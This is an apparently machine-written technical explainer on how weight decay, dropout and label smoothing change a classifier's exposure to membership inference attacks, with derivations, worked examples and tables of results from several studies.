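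The earlier argument about the minimum fails for these weights. Rescaling them doesn't change the loss, so the gradient of the loss is always perpendicular to the weight vector. But the condition $\nabla L = -\lambda w$ requires the gradient to be parallel to the weight vector. Both can be true only if the weights are zero, so the penalised loss has no minimum that determines how closely the model fits its training examples.

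Weight decay still affects training by changing the effective learning rate. If the weights halve, the output stays the same but the gradient doubles. A step of gradient descent is then twice as large on weights half the size, so it turns the weight vector about four times as far. Van Laarhoven defines the effective learning rate as $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow during training, so the effective learning rate falls towards zero.

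Zhang and colleagues measured how weight decay affects the effective learning rate in a ResNet32 network trained on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the first layer's effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training set). With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant until the scheduled cut in the learning rate. A higher effective rate makes the updates noisier, and earlier work had found that this noise reduces overfitting.

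Two experiments tested how much of weight decay's benefit came from its effect on the effective learning rate. The first applied weight decay to some layers and not others. Applying it to the final layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made little difference, while applying it to the other layers produced most of the gain in test accuracy. The second trained a network without weight decay, but after every epoch rescaled each layer's weights to the size they had reached in a network trained with it. Rescaling doesn't change the network's predictions, so it could affect only the effective learning rate. It removed almost all of the difference in test accuracy between the two networks, and adding weight decay to the final layer removed the rest. Overall, weight decay raised the test accuracy of ResNet32 from 73.6% to 77.7%.

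The final layer matters for membership inference, even though it contributed little to accuracy, because it produces the logits. Usually no normalisation follows it, so decay on its weights directly limits the size of the logits. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that decay on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can also regularise the model, as long as some path from them to the output has no further normalisation layer. In van Laarhoven's preliminary experiments, regularising these parameters made no difference to the results.

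In a network with batch normalisation, then, $\lambda$ does not determine members' confidence the way it does in the one-weight table. Zhang and colleagues note that weight decay sometimes improves training accuracy, which suggests that it does more than limit the fit. Its effect on attacks has to be measured, and it does not always protect members. Kaya and colleagues found that weight decay could raise an attack classifier's advantage by up to 35%.

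### Dropout

At each training step, dropout multiplies the output $h_j$ of each affected unit by a random number:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \xi_j h_j, \qquad \xi_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } r \\ 1/(1-r) & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the dropout rate. The factor $1/(1-r)$ keeps the average output the same. With a rate of 0.5, for example, a unit with an output of 3 passes on 0 in half of the steps and 6 in the other half.

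Every choice of units to drop gives a different subnetwork. A network with 20 units that can be dropped contains just over a million subnetworks, all sharing the same weights, and each training step improves a few of them slightly. After training, the developer normally switches dropout off and uses the whole network, whose output approximates an average over the subnetworks. For a single softmax layer with dropout on its inputs, the output is exactly the geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. This is because each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so its mean over all subnetworks equals its value without dropout.

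Dropout can make memorisation harder. If one unit detects the pink background, dropout removes it in a share $r$ of the training steps, and in those steps the network must recognise the face without it. Whether this changes the final model depends on how the rest of the network responds to the photograph. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and two features, and both features are present in a member. Without dropout, the weights (1, 1) and (5, −3) both give the member a logit of 2, and so a confidence of 0.88 in the correct class. The table shows the logits with a dropout rate of 0.5, where each row is equally likely.

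| Features kept | Logit with weights (1, 1) | Logit with weights (5, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| First only | 2 | 10 |
| Second only | 2 | −6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean loss** | 0.24 | 1.68 |

Without dropout, doubling the weights would lower the member's loss from 0.13 to 0.02 for both (1, 1) and (5, −3). With dropout, doubling them lowers the mean loss from 0.24 to 0.18 for (1, 1) but raises it from 1.68 to 3.17 for (5, −3). Dropout therefore discourages confident predictions that rest on one detail outweighing contrary evidence, but not those that several features support independently.

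The pink background resembles the (5, −3) case if the face alone would lead the network to the wrong person. But a large network can detect the background with many units. When dropout removes some of them, the others still detect it, so training can continue to raise the confidence.

### A penalty that fades as confidence rises

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what dropout amounts to in logistic regression, where a single layer of weights predicts one of two classes. They apply dropout to the input features. For an example with label $y$ (0 or 1) and logit $z$, the loss is

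$$\ell = -yz + \ln(1 + e^z)$$

Averaging over random masks leaves the first term unchanged, because the mean of the noisy logit is $z$. It raises the second term, because the curve $\ln(1 + e^z)$ bends upwards and the average of its values on either side of a point exceeds its value at the point. Dropout training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty that does not depend on the labels. To estimate the penalty, Wager and colleagues multiply half the curvature at $z$ by the variance of the noisy logit. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and the total over the training set is

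$$R \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2 w_j^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in example $i$. Like the L2 penalty, this one grows with the squared weights. But it also contains the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided, 0.09 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.0099 at a confidence of 0.99. The approximate penalty almost vanishes on members about which the model is already confident.

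Because of the factor $x_{ij}^2$, dropout also doesn't penalise a weight on examples where its feature is absent. Wager and colleagues conclude that dropout is better than L2 regularisation at learning features that are rare but informative. They tested this in a simulation with 75 training examples, 50 useful features that were each active 4% of the time and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples with an active useful feature, dropout was 73% accurate and L2 regularisation was 66% accurate.

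This strength weakens dropout's protection against membership inference, because a detail found in only one member is the rarest possible feature. In the linear example, weight decay lets such a detail add at most $1/(n\lambda)$ to the logit. Dropout's approximate penalty on the same weight comes only from that one member, and it becomes small once the model is confident about that member.

The one-weight classifier shows that this result does not depend on the approximation. With a dropout rate of 0.5, its input disappears in half of the steps, leaving a logit of 0 and a loss of $\ln 2$. In the other half it doubles. The mean loss is

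$$\frac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + e^{-2w})$$

which falls for as long as $w$ grows. Training has no finite minimum, so the confidence tends to 1, exactly as it does without regularisation. The next table gives the exact dropout penalty, which is the mean loss with dropout minus the loss without it, next to the approximation and an L2 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Weight | Confidence | Dropout penalty, approximate | Dropout penalty, exact | L2 penalty |
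|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.203 | 0.299 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.083 | 0.340 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 0.347 | 5.00 |

As the weight grows, the exact dropout penalty levels off at about 0.347 instead of fading to zero, but once it is flat, it no longer discourages larger weights. The L2 penalty keeps growing, so the weight settles at 1.63.

Wager and colleagues knew that their approximation is too low for very confident predictions. Schluter (2019) points out in *On approximating dropout noise injection* that the approximation for logistic regression comes from a Taylor series that does not converge, and therefore considers it an unsound basis for comparing dropout with other regularisers. This objection doesn't affect the exact column.

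Dropout limits confidence in some linear models. If a mask causes a correctly classified member to be misclassified, as with the weights (5, −3), scaling up the weights makes the loss on that mask grow without limit. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) explains when dropout's penalty in linear classification grows to infinity with the weights and when it stays bounded, and finds that it can fall as an individual weight rises. The penalty is less predictable in deep networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) finds that it can be negative, can depend on the labels, and often does not rise steadily with the dropout rate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a higher rate means stronger regularisation.

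### The network an attacker queries

Dropout is normally applied only during training. An attacker queries the finished network, in which every unit is active, and this network can fit the training examples much better than the noisy subnetworks did. In the one-weight example, the mean training loss with dropout never falls below 0.347, but the loss an attacker would compute for the member tends to 0.

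A developer who takes the training loss from the training log may therefore underestimate the gap between members and non-members, because the log usually records the loss with dropout on, while the test loss is measured with dropout off. To measure the gap an attacker would see, the developer has to run the finished model on its training set with dropout off. Similarly, if an attacker using Yeom and colleagues' threshold, the mean training loss, took it from the log, the threshold would be too high and the attack would misclassify more non-members as members.

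A developer could leave dropout on after deployment, so the same query gives slightly different answers each time. An attacker who can repeat the query can average the answers and remove most of this noise.

### Attacks on models trained with dropout

Salem and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results, using dropout at a rate of 0.5 on the input and hidden layers of their models. They assumed that the attacker knew this and trained the shadow model in the same way. On Purchase100, the attack's precision fell from 0.89 to 0.64 and its recall from 0.86 to 0.63. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that corresponds to a fall in advantage from about 0.75 to about 0.28. On CIFAR-100, precision and recall both fell by more than 30%. With dropout, the models' accuracy rose on more than half of the datasets. On Purchase50, a version of the shopping data with 50 classes, it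 rose from 72% to 83%.

The protection was uneven. Dropout made almost no difference to the attack on a model that classified newsgroup texts. It weakened the shadow-model attack more than the attack that uses a single cut-off on maximum confidence, whose recall rose on MNIST. On Purchase100, raising the dropout rate to 0.75 in both layers cut the shadow-model attack's precision and recall to 0.53, close to guessing, but very high rates lowered the model's accuracy, so Salem and colleagues recommended 0.5. They also found that the attack weakened most where dropout reduced overfitting most. Some of the undefended models were extremely overfitted, so dropout had a lot of overfitting to reduce.

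Leino and Fredrikson, however, tested dropout on nine datasets and found that in most cases it did not significantly change the accuracy of their attack. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights, and it looks for features on which the model relies more than it would if it had learned from the whole population. The training and test accuracies they report for some of the models help to explain this result.

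| Dataset | Training accuracy with dropout | Accuracy gap without dropout | Accuracy gap with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 97.7% | 74.2 points | 66.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 37.8 points | 33.2 points |
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 93.2% | 23.6 points | 20.2 points |
| Hepatitis (patient records) | 99.2% | 18.7 points | 14.3 points |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 99.9% | 15.8 points | 16.4 points |
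| MNIST | 99.8% | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |

The models still classified nearly all their members correctly. The accuracy gap narrowed on five of these six datasets, mostly because test accuracy improved, but it widened slightly on the face photographs. On CIFAR-100, even an attacker who checks only whether the prediction is right would have an advantage of 0.665 against the model trained with dropout. The white-box attack told members from non-members with 87.2% accuracy on that model and 70.9% on the CIFAR-10 model, which also used dropout. Leino and Fredrikson still consider dropout a practical defence because it provides modest protection and usually improves accuracy, whereas differential privacy sharply reduced accuracy on most of their datasets.

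The two papers do not contradict each other outright, because Salem and colleagues measured attacks on the model's outputs, while Leino and Fredrikson measured an attack on its internals, where a memorised detail can remain visible even if the outputs look ordinary. Their networks and training sets also differed.

The type of dropout matters in convolutional networks, which process images. Each channel in a convolutional layer applies one detector at every position in the image. Ordinary unit dropout switches off individual values within a channel, but neighbouring positions often carry nearly the same value, so the network can recover most of what is missing. Spatial dropout switches off whole channels, which removes a detector from the entire image.

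Kaya and colleagues tested unit dropout and spatial dropout separately on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each, they chose the rate that most weakened Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold attack while lowering the model's accuracy by no more than 5% in relative terms. Unit dropout reduced the threshold attack's advantage by 40% and an attack classifier's advantage by 42%. Spatial dropout reduced them by 68% and 63%. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate that gave the best accuracy also reduced the threshold attack's advantage by about half for both types. The rates that weakened the attack most were much higher, at 0.95 for unit dropout and 0.75 for spatial dropout. A developer who tunes dropout for accuracy alone will usually choose a rate well below the one that protects members best.

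*LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested dropout separately in language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, an open language model, for three epochs on news articles (AG News), conversations with an assistant (OAsst) or medical exam questions (MedQA), with various dropout rates in the added matrices. They then ran a range of attacks, including some that compare the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original pretrained model. The table shows the AUC of the best attack on each model.

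| Dropout rate | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 72.4% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 76.5% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| 0.45 | 74.1% | 71.1% | 76.9% |
| 0.85 | 68.6% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| 0.95 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.99 | 55.3% | 54.3% | 60.2% |

A dropout rate of 0.05, the default in these experiments, gave no protection. Rates of 0.85 and above gave substantial protection with surprisingly little increase in error. On AG News, the model's error on held-out text was 1.099 without dropout, 1.098 at a rate of 0.95 and 1.108 at a rate of 0.99. On MedQA, the error rose slightly more, from 0.952 to 0.959 and then 0.970. Rates this high would severely degrade most networks trained from scratch. They work here because dropout affects only the added matrices and not the frozen model, which supplies most of the ability. The result may therefore not apply to models trained from scratch.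 AUC is also an average over all examples, so a few unusual members may still be easy to identify.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) recommends a more moderate rate. Its experiments used LoRA to fine-tune a small Llama 3.2 model on medical conversations and then tried to extract the training text. Extraction is a different threat from membership inference, so a setting that stops a model from reproducing its training text may still let an attacker find out whose data was in the training set.

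In the *LoRA-Leak* experiments, weight decay strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed the best AUC by less than one percentage point. The decay was probably too weak to matter before training ended. With a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest setting shrank the weights by only one part in 100,000 at each step, or about 1% over 1,000 steps. The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the learning rate and the length of the training run, so developers who copy a value from another project should check it against their own settings.

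## How label smoothing changes a classifier's outputs

Label smoothing changes the label, whereas weight decay and dropout keep the one-hot label and make it harder for the model to fit. Smoothing moves a small share of the probability away from the correct class, so the loss on every member is lowest at the same confidence, which is below 1. With one-hot labels, training keeps pushing the model's confidence towards 1.

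### The smoothed target

For a classifier with $K$ classes, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* mixes the one-hot label with an even spread over all the classes:

$$t_y = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad t_j = \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \text{ for each wrong class } j$$

With 10 classes and a smoothing factor $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. Label noise gives the same targets on average if a developer keeps the true label 90% of the time and otherwise draws one of the 10 classes at random.

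Some papers spread $\varepsilon$ over the $K-1$ wrong classes only, so the correct class gets $1-\varepsilon$ and each wrong class gets $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) uses this version, and so does *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of membership attacks and defences. An $\varepsilon$ from these papers must be multiplied by $K/(K-1)$ to match the first convention. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with two classes an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives the correct class 0.95 under the first convention and 0.90 under the second. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* uses a default of 0.8, which leaves the correct class only 0.2. This is far stronger smoothing than the 0.1 common in image classification, so results from the two settings are not directly comparable.

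### The output with the lowest loss

The gradient on each logit is still the output minus the label. It is zero when the two match, so the best output for a member is the smoothed label itself. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. With $\varepsilon$ spread over all $K$ classes, that difference is

$$z_y - z_j = \ln\frac{t_y}{t_j} = \ln\left(\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} + 1\right)$$

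For 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the optimal gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5. The convention that spreads $\varepsilon$ over only the incorrect classes gives $\ln((K-1)(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or about 4.4. The table gives the scores an attacker would compute for a member at the optimum, with loss measured against the one-hot label.

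| Classes | ε | True-class confidence | Logit difference | One-hot loss | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Tends to 1 | Grows without limit | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.955 | 5.3 | 0.046 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.7 | 0.198 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 6.8 | 0.104 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9001 | 9.1 | 0.105 | 1.01 |

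The loss in the training log compares the output with the smoothed label, so it can never fall below that label's entropy. With 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would level off at 0.50, about five times the loss an attacker would compute for the same member from its original label.

### What happens above the target confidence

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, show that the smoothed loss equals the one-hot loss plus a simple penalty:

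$$\varepsilon\left(z_y - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\right)$$

The penalty is proportional to how far the correct class's logit exceeds the average logit, so its gradient is constant. With 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it adds 0.09 to the gradient on the correct class's logit and subtracts 0.01 from the gradient on each of the others, however confident the model is. The gradient of the one-hot loss shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct class. Once that class's probability exceeds 0.91, the penalty's gradient on its logit is larger than the one-hot gradient.

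| True-class confidence | Gradient on the correct logit, one-hot | Gradient on the correct logit, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.41 |
| 0.91 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.97 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | +0.089 |

A positive gradient lowers the logit, so smoothed training pushes down the correct logit of any member whose confidence has passed 0.91.

In the three-class example with logits 4, 1 and 0, doubling the logits cuts the one-hot loss from 0.066 to 0.003 but raises the smoothed loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from 0.30 to 0.47. Smoothing also pushes the probabilities of the wrong classes toward each other. The original logits give an output of (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the smoothed target is (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), so the next training step lowers the second logit and raises the third, whereas one-hot training would lower both.

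### The case for protection

With label smoothing, training no longer rewards the very low loss and entropy on members that threshold attacks rely on. In a well-fitted 10-class model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, members have a loss of about 0.094 and an entropy of about 0.50, so an attacker who labels only examples with an entropy below 0.1 as members would catch almost none of them. He and colleagues include smoothing among their defences because it makes the model less confident on its training examples.

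Smoothing also tends to improve accuracy on new data. Zhou and colleagues report that it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.4% to 76.9% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also report an increase from 68.1% to 69.7% for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, on CIFAR-100. If training accuracy stays the same, the gap between training and test accuracy narrows.

Non-members can end up near the target too. *Bag of Tricks* measured the difference between the largest logit and the average of the rest on ImageNet validation images, which the network had not trained on. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the theoretical difference is 9.1, and the measured differences centred on that value, with fewer extremes than in a network trained without smoothing. If every member and non-member landed on the target, the output gap would be zero.

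*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) describes an idealised case in which this happens. It studies a linear classifier with two classes, where each example consists of a fixed signal that identifies its class and random noise in the other features. When there are more training examples than features, the loss has a single minimum, at which the classifier ignores the noise. Every member and non-member then gets the same logit for its correct class.

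### The target applies only to members

The same analysis shows that the protection can fail when there are more features than training examples. The classifier can then use the noise and still give every member exactly the target logit. Non-members have different noise, so their logits scatter.

Suppose a developer trains a two-class linear classifier on a single training example with a signal of 1 and a noise value of 0.5, using $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and starting from zero weights. The target confidence is 0.95, which corresponds to a logit of $\ln 19$, or 2.94. Each step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 0.5, because those are the example's feature values. Training therefore stops at weights of 2.36 and 1.18.

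| Example | Signal | Noise | Logit | True-class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 1 | 0.5 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Non-member | 1 | −0.5 | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| Non-member | 1 | 1.5 | 4.12 | 0.98 |

The classifier labels all three examples correctly, but only the member has a confidence of 0.95. Gradient descent would lower the second non-member's logit only if that example were in the training set. Label smoothing can therefore keep members' confidence at a known value while non-members' confidence is above or below it, much as in the earlier thought experiment where members' confidence was always 0.8.

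How closely real networks resemble either case depends on how well the fit carries over to new data, which can't be determined from the loss formula. Label smoothing has performed poorly in attack experiments. Li and colleagues cite work in which it increased leakage while narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy.

### Tight, evenly spaced clusters

A classifier's last layer computes each class's logit by multiplying the previous layer's activations, known as the features, by that class's weights. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) treats these weights as a template for the class. A large logit means that the features lie close to the template. The smoothed target gives the correct class a high probability and all the others the same low one, so it favours features that are close to the correct template and equally far from the others.

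To look for this pattern, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and plotted the features of individual images on the plane through the classes' templates. Without smoothing, images of the same class formed broad clusters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. Accuracy explains little of this change, since the CIFAR-10 network scored 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it. On CIFAR-100, only the training images formed tight clusters, while validation images of the same classes spread towards the centre of the triangle. Beck and colleagues saw the same contrast in their simulations of a linear classifier.

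Tight clusters lose information about how images of the same class differ. An ordinary network might give one photograph of a poodle a slightly higher fish logit than another. Müller and colleagues found that smoothing almost entirely removed such differences. They estimated how much information the difference between two logits gave about which of 600 training images, drawn from two classes, had produced it. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to just above one bit, which is little more than is needed to tell the two classes apart.

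This loss of information affects distillation, where a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. Distillation uses the outputs on the teacher's training images, and smoothing makes those outputs nearly identical within a class.

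Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, measured the geometry over 800 epochs of training on three image datasets. They analysed it in terms of neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to shrink late in training towards one point per class, with the points evenly spaced. Networks trained with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ approached this state faster and more closely than networks trained with one-hot labels. The smoothed networks also had much smaller weights and features. Moderate smoothing factors produced more collapse than very small or very large ones.

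Guo and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which training can choose the features of each example freely, with penalties on the size of the features and the final weights. For $N$ training examples, the logit difference at the optimum is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{KN}\,\lambda} - K + 1\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the geometric mean of the two penalty strengths. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the formula derived above. The penalty simply adds to the smoothing factor. With 10 classes, 50,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.0001$ it adds about 0.07, so even with one-hot labels every member would have a confidence of about 0.94. Real networks cannot choose features freely, and developers normally penalise weights rather than features, but the result suggests that weight decay can also gather members at a common point below full confidence.

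Label smoothing can tighten clusters on new data at least as much as on training data. Zhou and colleagues computed the average distance between the features of images in the same class for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Smoothing reduced it from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. This agrees with the ImageNet result in *Bag of Tricks* and suggests that the contrast on CIFAR-100 is not universal. Even if these average distances were equal, outputs could still differ between training and validation images, because the two sets may lie at different distances from the target.

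The tighter features were also less useful for other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the ImageNet features to recognise CIFAR-10 images, it reached 81.4% accuracy with features from the ordinary network and 74.6% with features from the smoothed one.

### Effects on calibration

Label smoothing often improves calibration by making an overconfident network less confident. The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant after training. The table compares the two methods' calibration error on new data, in percent.

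| Study and dataset | ε | One-hot | One-hot, then scaled | Smoothed | Smoothed, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Not reported |
| Müller and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Guo and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
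| Guo and colleagues, STL-10 (photographs in 10 classes) | 0.05 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.5 | 2.1 |

Smoothing alone reduced the error in four of the five cases. On STL-10 it made the network underconfident. Temperature scaling of the one-hot network did better than smoothing in all five, and in the three cases where Guo and colleagues scaled both networks, the smoothed one was worse. They attribute this to the tight clusters: a misclassified test image can fall close to the centre of the wrong cluster, which makes the network confident in the mistake.

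In selective classification, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing consistently made models worse at choosing which answers to withhold, even when it improved overall accuracy. They trained networks on ImageNet photographs, tested them on a mixture of new photographs and sketches of the same objects, and kept the most confident 10% of predictions. Among the sketches in that 10%, the error rate was 6.4% without smoothing, 17.8% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 27.4% with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

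Their explanation is based on the constant penalty. With 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, smoothing adds 0.09 to the gradient on the largest logit when the prediction is correct, which pushes that logit down. When the prediction is wrong, smoothing subtracts 0.01, which pushes the logit up slightly. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the model fits well. Members are the examples a model fits best, so lowering average confidence need not bring them closer to non-members.

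### Confidence penalties and temperature scaling

A confidence penalty also discourages extreme outputs, and writers sometimes treat it as interchangeable with smoothing. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, add it to the one-hot loss by subtracting the output's entropy, multiplied by a strength $\beta$:

$$-\ln p_y - \beta H(p)$$

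Label smoothing and the confidence penalty both penalise the distance between the output $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. Smoothing uses $D(u\|p)$, which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches 0. The confidence penalty uses $D(p\|u)$, which never exceeds $\ln K$ for $K$ classes. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives the confidence penalty as a limiting case of a wider family of regularisers.

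The direction of the KL divergence affects how confident the model becomes on members. Like label smoothing, the confidence penalty has a finite optimum, which occurs at a logit difference of $1/(\beta p_y)$. Pereyra and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.1$ worked best on CIFAR-10 and $\beta = 1$ on MNIST, while the best smoothing factor was 0.1 on both. With 10 classes, the optimal true-class confidence is 0.9996 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.48 for $\beta = 1$. A $\beta$ of about 0.24 would match the 0.91 that label smoothing gives with a factor of 0.1. A developer who uses the penalty at its best CIFAR-10 setting therefore still trains members towards near-zero loss.

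The penalty's gradient also shrinks at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.999 and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty adds about 0.0009 to the gradient on the correct logit, while smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds 0.09. The penalty does not depend on the label, so it lowers the model's confidence in a wrong prediction as readily as in a right one.

Temperature scaling differs more sharply from label smoothing because it doesn't change the weights. Suppose a 10-class network trained on one-hot labels gives two members logit differences of 8 and 12. Dividing all its logits by 2.2 reduces the differences to about 3.6 and 5.5, which gives confidences of roughly 0.81 and 0.96. The average is close to what smoothing would produce, but the two members remain as distinct as before. Training with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ instead pulls both members towards a difference of 4.5, and rescaling the outputs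 cannot undo that.

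## Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing tested in the same experiments

Most of the attack results so far come from separate papers, each with its own networks, data and attacks, so they do not show which method protects members best. Two studies each tested weight decay, dropout and label smoothing against the same attacks on the same networks. Kaya and colleagues published one in 2020, before LiRA existed, and Khalil and colleagues published the other in 2025, using larger networks. In both, strong weight decay and dropout weakened the attacks but reduced accuracy somewhat, while label smoothing often made an attack stronger.

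### Loss and entropy attacks on two datasets

Khalil and colleagues trained a fully connected network on Purchase100 and a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They attacked the models with a threshold on the loss and a threshold on the entropy, and reported one AUC and one advantage per model, the advantage being measured at the best cut-off. They always combined dropout with weight decay at λ = 0.0005, so the effect of dropout itself is the difference from the model trained with that weight decay alone.

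| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Attack AUC | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.54% | 10.2 points | 57.27% | 0.139 |
| Early stopping | 89.58% | 7.3 points | 55.07% | 0.104 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 89.34% | 5.6 points | 53.25% | 0.073 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 88.37% | 4.3 points | 52.22% | 0.049 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.005 | 76.16% | 1.6 points | 50.92% | 0.017 |
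| λ = 0.0005 and dropout, r = 0.25 | 87.14% | 2.9 points | 51.87% | 0.037 |
| λ = 0.0005 and dropout, r = 0.5 | 84.45% | 2.1 points | 51.44% | 0.025 |
| Label smoothing | 88.52% | 10.6 points | 59.43% | 0.164 |
| DP-SGD, ε_DP = 2.38 | 61.21% | 0.5 points | 50.36% | 0.007 |

Weight decay at λ = 0.001 cut the membership inference advantage by about two thirds, and the model was still slightly more accurate than the undefended one. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.25 cut the advantage further but made the model 0.4 points less accurate than the undefended one. Label smoothing raised test accuracy by a point and the advantage by almost a fifth.

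The pattern on CIFAR-10 was less favourable.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap | Attack AUC | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87.91% | 12.1 points | 60.27% | 0.221 |
| Early stopping | 87.93% | 12.0 points | 60.21% | 0.220 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 91.46% | 8.5 points | 57.11% | 0.191 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 89.61% | 10.3 points | 58.07% | 0.205 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.005 | 59.71% | 0.6 points | 50.06% | 0.008 |
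| λ = 0.0005 and dropout, r = 0.25 | 91.78% | 8.1 points | 56.00% | 0.154 |
| λ = 0.0005 and dropout, r = 0.5 | 84.89% | 7.1 points | 53.61% | 0.075 |
| Label smoothing | 86.47% | 13.5 points | 67.33% | 0.370 |
| DP-SGD, ε_DP = 4.95 | 59.55% | 0.0 points | 50.00% | 0.005 |

The two smaller values of λ improved the accuracy but barely weakened the attack, and doubling λ from 0.0005 to 0.001 made both slightly worse. At 0.005 the network learned so poorly that it classified only 60% of its training images correctly, and the attack failed because the network had retained little about them to detect. Khalil and colleagues tested nothing between 0.001 and 0.005, so a useful setting may lie in that range. Dropout helped more on this dataset. Added at a rate of 0.25, it gave the most accurate model in the table and lowered the attack's advantage from 0.191 to 0.154. Raising the rate to 0.5 halved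 the remaining advantage, but test accuracy fell to three points below that of the undefended model.

Label smoothing raised the advantage by about two thirds. The advantage rose on both datasets, but the result is hard to compare with others because the two tables do not give the smoothing factor.

Comparing the attack advantage with the accuracy gap gives a rough idea of where the leakage comes from. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the correctness attack has an advantage of 0.121, equal to the accuracy gap. The full attack has an advantage of 0.221, so the confidence scores add about 0.10. They still add about 0.11 with weight decay at λ = 0.0005, so the small reduction in leakage came from fewer mistakes on new images. The scores add almost nothing with dropout at 0.5 and about 0.24 with label smoothing. Smoothing widened the accuracy gap by only 1.5 points, so almost all of the extra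 leakage came from the confidence scores.

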